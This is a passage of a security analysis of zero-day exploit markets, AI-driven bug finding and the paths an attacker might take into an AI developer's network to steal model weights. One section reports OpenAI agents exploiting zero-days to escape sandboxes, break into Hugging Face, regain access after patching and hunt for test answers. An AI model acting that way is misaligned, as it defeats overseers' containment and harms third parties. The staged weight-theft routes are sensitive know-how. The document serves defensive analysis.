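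### Are zero-days only a tool for states?

RAND gives individual zero-days a score of 4, which already places them within reach of criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3). The cases from 2025 support the view that state operations (OC4 and OC5) are not the only users of such flaws.

They support the high number less well. In one year, Google attributed nine zero-days to all criminal groups combined, and in the Oracle campaign the attackers chose a product and stole from whoever used it. A thief who wants one company's weights instead has to find or buy a flaw in something that company runs. The exploits that spread furthest are also often the wrong kind for stealing weights. An iPhone exploit chain may let a spy read an engineer's messages and steal their login codes, but it won't run on the Linux servers where the weights are.

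For zero-days at scale, RAND scores OC3 at 2 and OC4 at 4, and the public cases don't suggest that the gap has closed. The criminals who used Coruna had 23 exploits, more than many states may hold for a single product, but none of the chains worked on an updated phone. EpMe and the Trenchant exploits were still secret when others obtained them, but the first known recipients of EpMe were a state's hackers, and the first known recipient of the Trenchant exploits was a broker that sells to a state.

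Attackers in the middle of the scale have become harder to classify. A government with few skilled hackers of its own can rent phone exploits as good as those of a leading intelligence service. The vendor will replace them when they fail, whereas a criminal syndicate that loses its only zero-day has no such supplier. The government then has OC4 tools for one step of the theft and perhaps OC3 staff for the rest.

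## How AI bug hunting changes the supply and value of exploits

AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used software much faster and more cheaply than human researchers can. This adds to stockpiles by giving attackers more flaws to choose from. But defenders can use the same models to find and patch flaws that attackers already hold, which shrinks stockpiles and may make exploits stop working sooner.

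### When a stockpile grows and when it shrinks

If an attacker finds flaws at a steady rate, the stockpile levels off at the number found each year multiplied by their mean life in years. AI therefore enlarges the stockpile only if it increases yearly finds by a larger factor than it shortens the mean life. The table starts from the earlier example of ten finds a year and Ablon and Bogart's estimate of a 6.9-year mean life.

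| Flaws found a year | Mean life | Eventual stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 years | 69 |
| 30 | 6.9 years | 207 |
| 30 | 1 year | 30 |
| 69 | 1 year | 69 |
| 100 | 1 year | 100 |
| 100 | 3 months | 25 |

Regular scanning by defenders could make exploits last a much shorter time. Suppose two better AI models come out each year, and software makers use each one to find and patch 20 percent of the flaws an attacker still holds. After a year, the attacker would have 64 percent of the original flaws left, or 55 percent after including the ordinary risk of exposure, which is about 13 percent a year. The mean life of a flaw would fall from 6.9 years to 1.7. To keep a stockpile of 69, the attacker would have to find 41 flaws a year instead of ten.

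When flaws don't last long, a head start also loses most of its value. Suppose an agency holds 69 flaws and a newcomer holds none, each finds 30 a year, and flaws, old and new, last one year on average. After three years, the agency would hold 32 and the newcomer 29. If each instead found ten a year and flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, the agency would still hold 69 after three years and the newcomer only 24.

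### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept this model from the public because it thought no company's safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. The partners were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Any attacker who already knew of one of these 271 flaws could no longer use it on computers that had installed the update.

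Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094, or 62 percent, were as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, the scan turned up nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Few of them may be useful to an attacker, but if attackers could turn one in twenty into a working exploit, they would have about 195, almost as many as the 207 that Ablon and Bogart's research group collected in 14 years.

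Language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, a standard benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Most of these figures come from the company that sells the model. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic has released too little detail for outsiders to judge the results. If he is right about the other models, the ability is already more widespread than Anthropic's account implies, and attackers are less far behind. Anthropic itself has been widening access, and in October it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still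 the Hard Part*.

Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic now counts 94 percent of reviewed candidates as valid, a far higher share than Stenberg found, though curl is only one project. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them.

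### Found but not fixed

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploited flaws, has counted the Glasswing findings published as CVEs, which are entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The figures in the table are from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | Mid-2026 | November 2026 |
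|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by Anthropic | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic | 126 | 442 |
| CVEs known to have been exploited | 1 | 2 |

VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The small numbers show that few of the findings have led to known attacks. But they are a poor measure of what an attacker could find with a similar model, because an attacker doesn't have to write a report, wait for a volunteer to read it or obtain a catalogue entry. The number of confirmed flaws is more relevant. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 2 November reviewers had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or 17 percent, and confirmed 6,009.

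Slow patching also limits how far AI shortens the lives of exploits. If Anthropic finds a flaw that an intelligence agency already holds, the agency's exploit keeps working until somebody writes a patch and the target installs it. In November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 4,866 flaws that it had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 217 that it had marked as fixed. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the reported flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed patches at the end of the month, which would still be only about 12 percent. It is unclear why the two counts differ so much.

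In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, Anthropic said that most of the reports were still within the 90 days it allowed for a fix and that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. It also acknowledged that many maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. By November, the 90-day limit explained much less of the gap. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and marked only 15 more as fixed.

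Companies that fix their own code can work much faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Exploits for well-staffed commercial products will therefore probably lose their value sooner than exploits for open-source components that a few volunteers maintain.

### Signs that flaws stay secret for less time

Organisations that report many flaws have started to act as if others will soon find the same ones. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time between telling a vendor about a serious flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. One reason Anthropic gives is that the rate of rediscovery is rising, but it doesn't provide a figure.

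Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Google's Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that the risk of several parties discovering the same flaw has grown. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero publishes details of a flaw 90 days after notifying the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. It plans to shorten this period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

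Both organisations see enough reports to notice a change, and both have committed to tighter deadlines because of it. But neither has published a rate to compare with the earlier figures from Ablon and Bogart or Herr and colleagues.

The closest thing to such a rate is the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, about 23 percent of the entries. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find and fix the flaws during the wait, and sees the increase as confirmation. However, Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches, so much of the increase may come from a single update. Some duplicates may also be flaws that Anthropic's own model reported twice.

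An exploit may remain useful even after a strict disclosure deadline. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder publishes the details anyway. An attacker who already had an exploit can still use it, though the flaw is no longer secret, and many others can now build their own.

### What attackers have used so far

Known attacks have increased much less than discoveries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the first eight months of 2026 with 2025. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports. The monthly averages for exploited flaws were as follows, with the n-days calculated as the remainder:

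| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |
| Total | 10.5 | 18 |

Zero-days thus account for only three of the 7.5 additional flaws a month. Half of that increase is due to August, when attackers used 22 zero-days. Without August, the monthly average for 2026 would be between nine and ten. Google's researchers attribute the overall rise to rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days", The Record reported. They think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches than to look for unknown flaws.

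VulnCheck's data for January to June show no increase in zero-days. The company recorded 495 newly exploited flaws, 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while new CVEs grew by 45 percent. Attackers had used 23 percent of the 495 on or before the day of publication, compared with 29 percent in 2025. That is about 116 flaws, down from roughly 130 in the second half of 2025 by the same calculation.

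Like the earlier counts, these include only detected attacks. The modest rise could mean that AI has not yet given attackers many zero-days, or that it has, but investigators have not yet found the attacks.

At least one criminal group seems to have used AI to build a zero-day exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported the case in May as the first it knew of. According to The Next Web, the flaw was a logic error, meaning the program worked as its programmers intended but their design was insecure. A fuzzer would miss a flaw like that because nothing crashes. The criminals had attacked many victims at once before and were planning to do so again, but Google found the exploit and told the vendor, apparently in time to stop the attack.

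Many of the flaws that AI finds are serious. In Google's study, half of the flaws it identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI agents at critical systems, so the difference doesn't show that AI is inherently better at finding dangerous flaws. The number of high-risk flaws disclosed each month also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, but they still made up only 3 percent of the total (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

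VulnCheck looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI and reported. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the rate for all flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be between 0.7 and 2.2 percent. The sample also includes only credited discoveries, so it leaves out the flaws that matter most for stockpiles, which are those that attackers find with AI and keep secret.

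### Half-days

Exploit traders have to price unknown flaws that an AI model may find next month. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the term "half-day" for a zero-day that is already "halfway to n" before anyone finds it, because it is in software that frontier models examine heavily. A buyer must assume that such an exploit will have a short life.

d'Antoine works for Margin Research, a security company, and writes from inside the exploit trade. She gives two reasons to expect short lives in popular software. Many of the best exploit developers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where their skills go into models that anyone with access can use. And popular products are the natural ones to train those models on, because the experts know them well and so much depends on them.

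D'Antoine also points out risks for the buyer. A rival may already hold the same exploit. The seller may have found it with somebody else's AI tool, and the tool's owner might know about it too. Some customers may stop buying because they expect to produce their own. She therefore predicts sudden gluts and shortages. For example, a new open model might give many sellers similar exploits for one product, until the vendor runs the same model and patches everything it finds.

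d'Antoine offers no measurements of how long half-days last, but the effect on a sale is easy to work out for an assumed life. Under the earlier contract with instalments of 50, 25 and 25 percent, a seller whose exploit lasts three months on average can expect 81 percent of the agreed price, down from 94 percent for one that lasts a year.

Keeping access becomes much more expensive for the buyer when exploits fail sooner. At $100,000 per exploit, replacing each one as it fails costs $100,000 a year if they last a year on average, and $400,000 if they last three months. The higher figure is 40 percent of the budget RAND assigns to a criminal syndicate's whole operation. If a theft needs three of these three-month exploits in sequence, the chain lasts only one month on average. That is a serious problem for a spy who wants to read an engineer's messages for a year, but less of one for a thief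 who can copy the weights within a week of breaking in.

### The cost of a search and the price of an exploit

The cost of finding a flaw can fall without exploit prices falling as much. Xint, which sells AI bug hunting, tested seven generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs scripts from web pages. The flaw was not in their training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best model available eight months earlier ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

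This is one flaw, and Xint knew it was there. An attacker also pays for searches that find nothing and for checking false alarms, and then has to write a reliable exploit. A flaw in V8 usually gets the attacker only as far as the browser's sandbox, so they need a second exploit to reach the rest of the computer. These later steps may account for most of the price brokers pay.

Still, cheap searches could greatly help attackers who can't afford to buy exploits. If only one search in a thousand led to a usable flaw, each usable flaw would cost $4,240 to find at Xint's September price. That is less than half the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to a lone professional (OC2). In 2024, RAND scored such an attacker's chances with an individual zero-day at 2, which is probably too low now, at least for products that AI models can search well.

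Market prices show little sign yet of falling. The forum listings that Positive Technologies described date from May 2026, which may have been too early for a change. No broker seems to have publicly cut its offers because of AI. Stable prices would also be hard to interpret, because cheaper discovery should push prices down while demand from customers who have to replace exploits more often should push them up.

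### Using exploits before they expire

If exploits last less time, states have a reason to use up their stockpiles instead of holding them, because they lose less by exposing an exploit that would soon stop working anyway. For example, if an exploit is worth $100,000 a year to an agency, exposure destroys $690,000 of expected value when the exploit would otherwise last 6.9 years, but $25,000 when it would last three months. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss from one operation falls from $69,000 to $2,500.

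An agency that reasoned this way would attack more targets, including some it previously thought not worth the risk. It would probably also expose more exploits, which would lead to more patches and shorten exploits' lives further. The 22 zero-days of August 2026 are consistent with the start of such a rush, but a single month could just as well be chance. Leading AI developers would probably notice less of a change than ordinary companies, since their weights are already valuable enough to justify an agency's best exploits. The main difference for them may be that an attack comes sooner.

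An agency can run the available AI models on the products it has exploits for and see which flaws in its stockpile they find. It would then use those flaws soon and keep the ones the models miss. The agency would have to repeat the test with every new model, and it could not run models that a developer has kept to itself.

Flaws in closed, obscure or specialised products are the most likely to keep their value. d'Antoine's argument applies only to heavily scanned software, and Google's explanation for the severity of AI-found flaws implies that researchers concentrate on some systems and neglect others. Outsiders can read open-source code directly, but for a closed product they usually have only the finished program, which is harder to analyse. The vendor can scan its own code, so a closed product from a large company may become safer than an open one. A small supplier may lack the money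 and staff to do so.

An AI developer runs all these kinds of software. Its servers run Linux, which many people scan for flaws. Its internal programs are closed to outsiders, but the developer can scan them itself. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although that number doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. Specialised products from smaller suppliers may get neither kind of scanning, so a zero-day in one of them could remain useful for years.

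## Where an exploit gives entry to an AI developer's network

An attacker on the internet usually has to get through several systems to reach a model's weights. A zero-day normally gives control of only one system, so the attacker needs another exploit or a stolen password for the next. The break-ins at Google, Kaspersky and OpenAI each involved only part of this route.

### From the internet to the weights

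AI developers don't publish plans of their networks, so the table shows a typical arrangement. A *cluster* is a group of servers that share the same work.

| Stage | Flaws that matter most | What the attacker gains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls, gateways and public websites | Remote code execution, or a way around the login | A foothold at the edge, and sometimes passwords that pass through it | Access to machines inside |
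| Staff laptops and phones | Exploit chains that start with a web page, message or file | One employee's files, messages and open logins | Rights that the employee doesn't have |
| Internal services, such as code repositories and login systems | Remote code execution, or faulty permission checks | Source code, stored passwords and keys | Control of the machines that run models |
| Cluster management | Privilege escalation, or flaws in the program that assigns jobs | Power to start jobs and read secrets on many servers | Sometimes the keys that decrypt the weights |
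| Servers that store or run the model | Escape from a restricted area, or flaws in the program that runs the model | The weights | A way to copy out terabytes unnoticed |

The first two stages are alternatives, since an attacker who controls a laptop may not need to break the firewall. After that, an exploit for one stage rarely works at the next because the software is different. Even within one stage, the attacker may need to escalate privileges, for example to read stored passwords.

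That leaves four barriers. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of passing each one, and the chances are independent, the chance of passing all four is 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 6 percent. These figures understate an attacker's chances, because a single account can get them past several barriers. If a cluster administrator works from an ordinary laptop, whoever controls the laptop may be able to go straight to the cluster.

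### Firewalls and gateways

An edge device must accept connections from unknown users, and it is also connected to the internal network. Charrier and colleagues report that just over half of the zero-day use that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 involved edge devices and security appliances. Many of the flaws in these products were simple failures to check what a user had sent, or to check properly whether the user had permission. An exploit for such a flaw often works reliably because it doesn't depend on how the device's memory is arranged, which may help explain why brokers pay much less for it than for a chain of exploits for a phone.

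In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded newly exploited flaws in products from most makers of edge devices, including Cisco, Palo Alto, Fortinet, Juniper and F5.

An attacker who controls a firewall may be able to watch traffic, collect passwords and try to connect to internal machines. Getting into those machines still requires a login or another exploit, but the attacker can take time to get one because edge devices such as firewalls are hard to monitor.

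A campaign in 2025 showed another use for such access. Espionage operators linked to China installed malware called BRICKSTORM at technology companies and stole their intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal development documents. Charrier and colleagues suggest that the thieves could use this material to find new flaws in the companies' products and then attack their customers. If they are right, one break-in at a firewall maker could yield several zero-days, because source code makes it much easier to search a closed product for flaws. An AI developer that uses the firewall could then lose a layer of protection.

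### Laptops and phones

In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in January 2010, attackers used a zero-day in the Internet Explorer browser against Google and other companies. An employee only had to open a web page for the attackers to gain control of the computer, which they then used to get further into the network. RAND lists Google among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security, and cites a 2010 *Wired* report that the hackers had been able to alter source code. Staff computers at an AI developer are similarly valuable to attackers because researchers need them to reach code and start training runs.

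Operation Triangulation shows how much effort a single stage can take. The attackers sent employees of the security company Kaspersky an iPhone message with a hidden attachment, which took effect without any action by the recipient. They used four zero-days, all of them to take over the phone and install spyware on it. To get from the phone to a company server, they would have needed something else, such as a login code read from the employee's messages. Kaspersky noticed the attack in 2023 through unusual traffic on its office wireless network, about four years after the oldest traces of infection, which dated from 2019.

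Programmers now also run AI coding agents on their computers, and these agents read outside files and carry out commands. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that a contestant demonstrated at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. If a user visited a malicious page or opened a malicious file, the attacker could run code with that user's rights. OpenAI has released an update. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust separately obtained tokens, which work as temporary passwords, for code repositories that a coding agent could use.

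An AI developer may be exposed to flaws in its own tools. *Claude Code GitHub Action Flaw Let One Malicious Issue Hijack Repositories* (The Hacker News, June 2026) describes a flaw that a researcher found in a tool connecting Anthropic's coding agent to GitHub, a code-hosting service. An attacker could take over a vulnerable repository by posting one message in its public issue list. Anthropic's repository for the tool used the same set-up, so an attacker could have altered the tool and passed the change on to other projects that use it.

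Attackers can reach many of a company's laptops more quickly through the programs that manage them. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited flaws in such programs, and in security and developer tools, faster than flaws in most other kinds of product. It thinks this is because companies install these tools widely and give them extensive access.

### Internal services and employee accounts

Three researchers from the security company Hacktron used a flaw in a public forum to reach OpenAI's internal code in 2026. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) dates the work to 23–25 July, but *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) puts it a month earlier.

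The first flaw was in libheif, a small program the forum used to decode uploaded pictures. The researchers exploited it to take control of the forum's server, which lay outside OpenAI's internal systems. The second flaw was in OpenAI's login system. Employees signed in to the forum with the same identity they used for ChatGPT and Codex, and the researchers took over several of those accounts. One employee's Codex account had access to the internal code repository, where the researchers proposed a harmless change to prove their access, then stopped. The attack took less than 72 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026).

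Deutscher cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources as saying the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report and paid a reward of $6,500. A broker's advertised price for one firewall exploit is about 15 times that amount.

The developers of libheif had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, so it was not strictly a zero-day. But nobody had marked the change as a security fix, so it never reached the version the forum was running. Six of the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's study used flaws of this kind. For a defender, such a flaw is much like a zero-day, because nobody issues a security notice advising an update.

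Trent blames the login system more than the forum, since an attacker who controlled any other service with the same login could have done the same. This seems right, because attackers who need a second exploit usually need it because the first only gets them into an unimportant machine, and the shared login removed that protection. With separate logins, the researchers would have gained little beyond access to the forum server.

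As part of the wider project, Hacktron also sent thousands of malformed pictures to companies that used related image software, to test how many would notice. Some of the companies' image processors crashed. According to Trent, Hacktron said that only Shopify detected the activity.

### GPU drivers, containers and inference servers

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning infrastructure is "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. He attributed this partly to the speed at which companies bring products to market. The programs used to train models and monitor training depend on large numbers of other programs, any of which may have flaws, and the instructions for some of them warn against using them in a secure environment. He added that outside experts usually don't audit the firmware of GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. (Firmware is the software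 built into a device.)

Using a GPU also weakens the separation between jobs on a server. Companies often run each job in a *container*, which separates it from other jobs but shares the core of the operating system with them. To use the GPU, a job has to communicate with the GPU's driver, part of which runs in that core with full rights. A flaw in the driver, or in the tool that connects containers to it, may let code in one container take over the server. If another container on that server is running a model, the attacker may be able to read the model's weights from memory.

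An *inference server* is the program that loads a model and answers requests. It normally needs the weights in usable form, so an exploit that runs code inside it could reach them without another privilege escalation. The server also processes text from strangers, so an attacker could in principle exploit it without compromising a staff laptop. However, other programs usually receive the requests first and may reject a malformed one.

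Pwn2Own added a category for AI software at its Berlin contest in May 2025. One team won $30,000 for an exploit against Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Another won the same amount for combining four flaws to exploit Nvidia's Triton inference server. Researchers can thus break software close to the weights for far less than brokers offer for phone exploits. But a thief must first reach the server, which contestants can access directly, and it may not have the standard configuration used in the contest.

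RAND lists flaws in machine-learning software as a separate attack vector, along with prompts that cause a system to run code. Most of the experts it consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. RAND consulted them before attackers had exploited many AI products.

### AI products that attackers have exploited

VulnCheck identified 28 flaws in AI products for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. They made up about 6 percent of the 495 newly exploited flaws in all products. The table describes five of these products and the general risk that each one's function creates.

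| Product | What it does | What an attacker who controls it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | Spreads jobs over many machines | The ability to run code throughout a cluster |
| MLflow | Records training runs and model versions | The location of model files, and possibly the files |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to models from several providers (an *AI gateway*) | The access keys for those providers, and users' requests |
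| Langflow | Connects models, data and tools into automated workflows | Passwords and keys for whatever it connects |
| Ollama | Runs downloadable models on a user's own machine | Control of that machine and the models on it |

Workload schedulers such as Ray, which assign jobs to machines, are useful targets because their purpose is to run code that users submit. An attacker who gets past a scheduler's access controls may need no further exploit to run code on the other machines. Whether the attacker can then copy the weights depends on what the scheduler's jobs are allowed to read.

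VulnCheck, which runs vulnerable machines as bait, saw attackers use ten of the 28 flaws against them. After breaking into Langflow, attackers collected passwords and keys, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and tried to move to other machines. They also installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. This looks like ordinary crime by attackers who wanted free computing power and access to paid models. A group looking for one company's weights would be unlikely to mine cryptocurrency, because doing so could draw attention to the break-in.

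The 28 flaws are also not all zero-days, because VulnCheck counts a flaw whenever evidence of exploitation appears, even years after disclosure. VulnCheck does not identify any frontier developer as a victim in this count. Such a company may write its own scheduler and gateway, or keep these products where outsiders can't reach them. The risk is probably greater for smaller firms that the developer allows to host or test its models. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, which summarises a Google study, reports that attackers increasingly use AI tools and related software to get into networks.

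### OpenAI's models inside OpenAI's network

AI agents, acting without a human attacker, carried out the best-documented use of zero-days inside a frontier developer's network. In mid-2026 OpenAI was training and testing models in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were meant to have no internet access. The models could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. The agents reached the internet, broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face and eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

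The incident shows how an attacker who is already inside the network might continue. It provides no evidence about firewalls or laptops, because the agents started inside the network. The package service was an internal product that many sandboxes could reach, and it had the internet connection that the sandboxes lacked, so controlling it was much more useful than controlling another sandbox.

The incident also supports RAND's argument that a large supply of zero-days changes the defender's problem. The agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team began closing the known routes after an outage on 4 July, and had patched the zero-day the agents were using by 6 July. Two days later the agents had regained internet access and were communicating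 again by another method. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that JFrog's release notes list eight separate flaws credited to OpenAI. An attacker with only one of them would have had to start again after the patch.

At Hugging Face, the agents used leaked passwords and two zero-days to run code on the company's servers. They then needed fewer zero-days, relying on credentials found there and ordinary configuration mistakes to reach the production database, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

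OpenAI's account mentions no theft of weights. The research cluster supported the virtual machines used for testing, and a thief would still have needed access to wherever the company kept the weights. The agents were looking for answers to test questions and, unlike a careful spy, were so active that they caused the outage that alerted the security team. Even so, 54 days passed between their first unintended internet access, on 26 May, and the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to connect the events. One internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not understand its significance.

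### Public cases involving AI developers

No outside attacker is widely reported to have used a zero-day to break into a frontier AI developer's network. In the known intrusions by outsiders, the attackers used other methods or their method is not public.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its AI designs from employees' discussions. Digital Trends reported that the breach did not affect the systems holding the company's code. In another case, malicious software packages infected two OpenAI employees' laptops, and the attackers took account credentials but did not reach production systems. Hackread reported that a group linked to the chat service Discord gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model through a vendor in April 2026, with no evidence that Anthropic's core systems were affected. Access of this kind gives an intruder much less than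 the weights would, because the developer can withdraw it.

Model weights have also leaked, and a leak cannot be reversed once copies are public. RAND cites leaks from Meta and the French developer Mistral, and considers at least one of the two models to have been among the best available at the time. Both leaks apparently came from people the companies had given access to, so neither required an exploit.

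The more often zero-day attacks become public, the more the lack of a known case suggests that none has occurred. If *n* break-ins have occurred and each has an independent chance *d* of being public by now, the chance that none is public is (1 − *d*)^*n*.

| Break-ins that occurred | Chance of silence if 10% become public | Chance of silence if 50% become public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
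| 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |

The silence is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks by criminals who announce themselves to demand money, but weak evidence against a few quiet operations by states. If RAND's national security experts are right that most such state operations stay secret, the 10 percent column is closer to the truth for them, and even 10 percent may be too high.

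A victim may not know it has been attacked. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers used a software supplier's updates to enter more than 200 chosen organisations, including Microsoft and the security company FireEye. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers had about 14 months of undetected access. Many of the most capable AI models are less than 14 months old, so an equally long intrusion could have begun before their release and still be undetected.

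A victim that discovers an intrusion may not disclose it. OpenAI told its employees and board about the 2023 intrusion but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and the company did not consider the attack a threat to national security. The *New York Times* reported it the following year. If a state copied a model's weights and ran them only on its own computers, the developer would still have its own copy and would not notice anything missing.

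## Why patching does not close this route

Installing patches quickly protects a company well against attackers who wait for flaws to become public, but does very little against a state that has secretly held a zero-day for years.

### Three parts of an exploit's useful life

An attacker can use an exploit against a company until the company installs a fix. For a zero-day, that time has three parts:

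1. *Private life:* the attacker knows about the flaw, but the vendor and the public don't.
2. *Disclosure to patch:* the flaw is public, but the vendor has not issued a patch.
3. *Patch to installation:* a patch exists, but the company has not installed it.

A company's own patching shortens only the third part. Suppose the private life is 6.9 years, or about 2,520 days, the mean Ablon and Bogart estimated. For the second part, 13 days is reasonable, because *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) found a median of 13.3 days among exploited flaws whose patch came after disclosure. If the company then takes 30 days to install the patch, the attacker can use the exploit for 2,563 days. Cutting installation to three days reduces the total by about 1 percent, to 2,536 days.

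The result depends heavily on the private life:

| Private life | Total, 30-day installation | Total, 3-day installation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (Ablon and Bogart's mean) | 2,563 days | 2,536 days | 1% |
| 1.7 years (the earlier example of vendors scanning with each new AI model) | 663 days | 636 days | 4% |
| 312 days (average length of attacks before disclosure) | 355 days | 328 days | 8% |
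| None (the attacker waits for disclosure) | 43 days | 16 days | 63% |

The 312-day figure comes from a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite. Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for between 19 days and 30 months. These periods measure how long attackers used the flaws, which they may have known about for longer.

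When an attacker relies entirely on n-days, nearly all of the company's exposure comes from its own delay in installing patches. If the vendor publishes the patch and the flaw together, as often happens, that delay is the only exposure left, and installing in three days instead of 30 removes 90 percent of it.

These totals count every day equally, although days after disclosure are usually far more dangerous because anyone can then use the flaw, rather than only a few groups. Bilge and Dumitraş found that the number of attacks rose up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. The 27 days saved could therefore spare a company more attacks than it faced in all the years before disclosure. The 1 percent figure applies to a company worried about one particular state that already has the exploit.

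### What faster installation prevents

VulnCheck sorted the 495 flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 by the time between publication and the first evidence of an attack:

| First known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

Assuming a patch was available when each flaw was published, a company that installed every patch within 31 days would have fixed 304 of these flaws, or 61 percent, before the first known attack. Installing every patch immediately would have fixed at most another 75 in time. No installation policy could have fixed the other 116 before they were attacked.

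The first share, of flaws that attackers exploited early, fell from 28.93 percent in 2025 to 23.43 percent. The median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80, which makes prompt patching more valuable. A third of the flaws were in website software, much of it WordPress plug-ins, so the mix of products differs from that of an AI developer.

An earlier Google analysis, cited by the security company StackHawk, counts from the release of the patch instead. Of the n-days that were eventually exploited, attackers had used 12 percent within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. For more than half of these flaws, attacks therefore begin before a company that takes a month to install patches has fixed them.

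RAND's benchmarks for SL1 call for updating company devices within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. At SL2, personal devices have seven days and production systems have 21, and the company blocks any that miss the deadline. RAND goes beyond patching at SL4, where the main new software measure is to limit how much software an attacker can reach.

### Why time-to-exploit figures disagree

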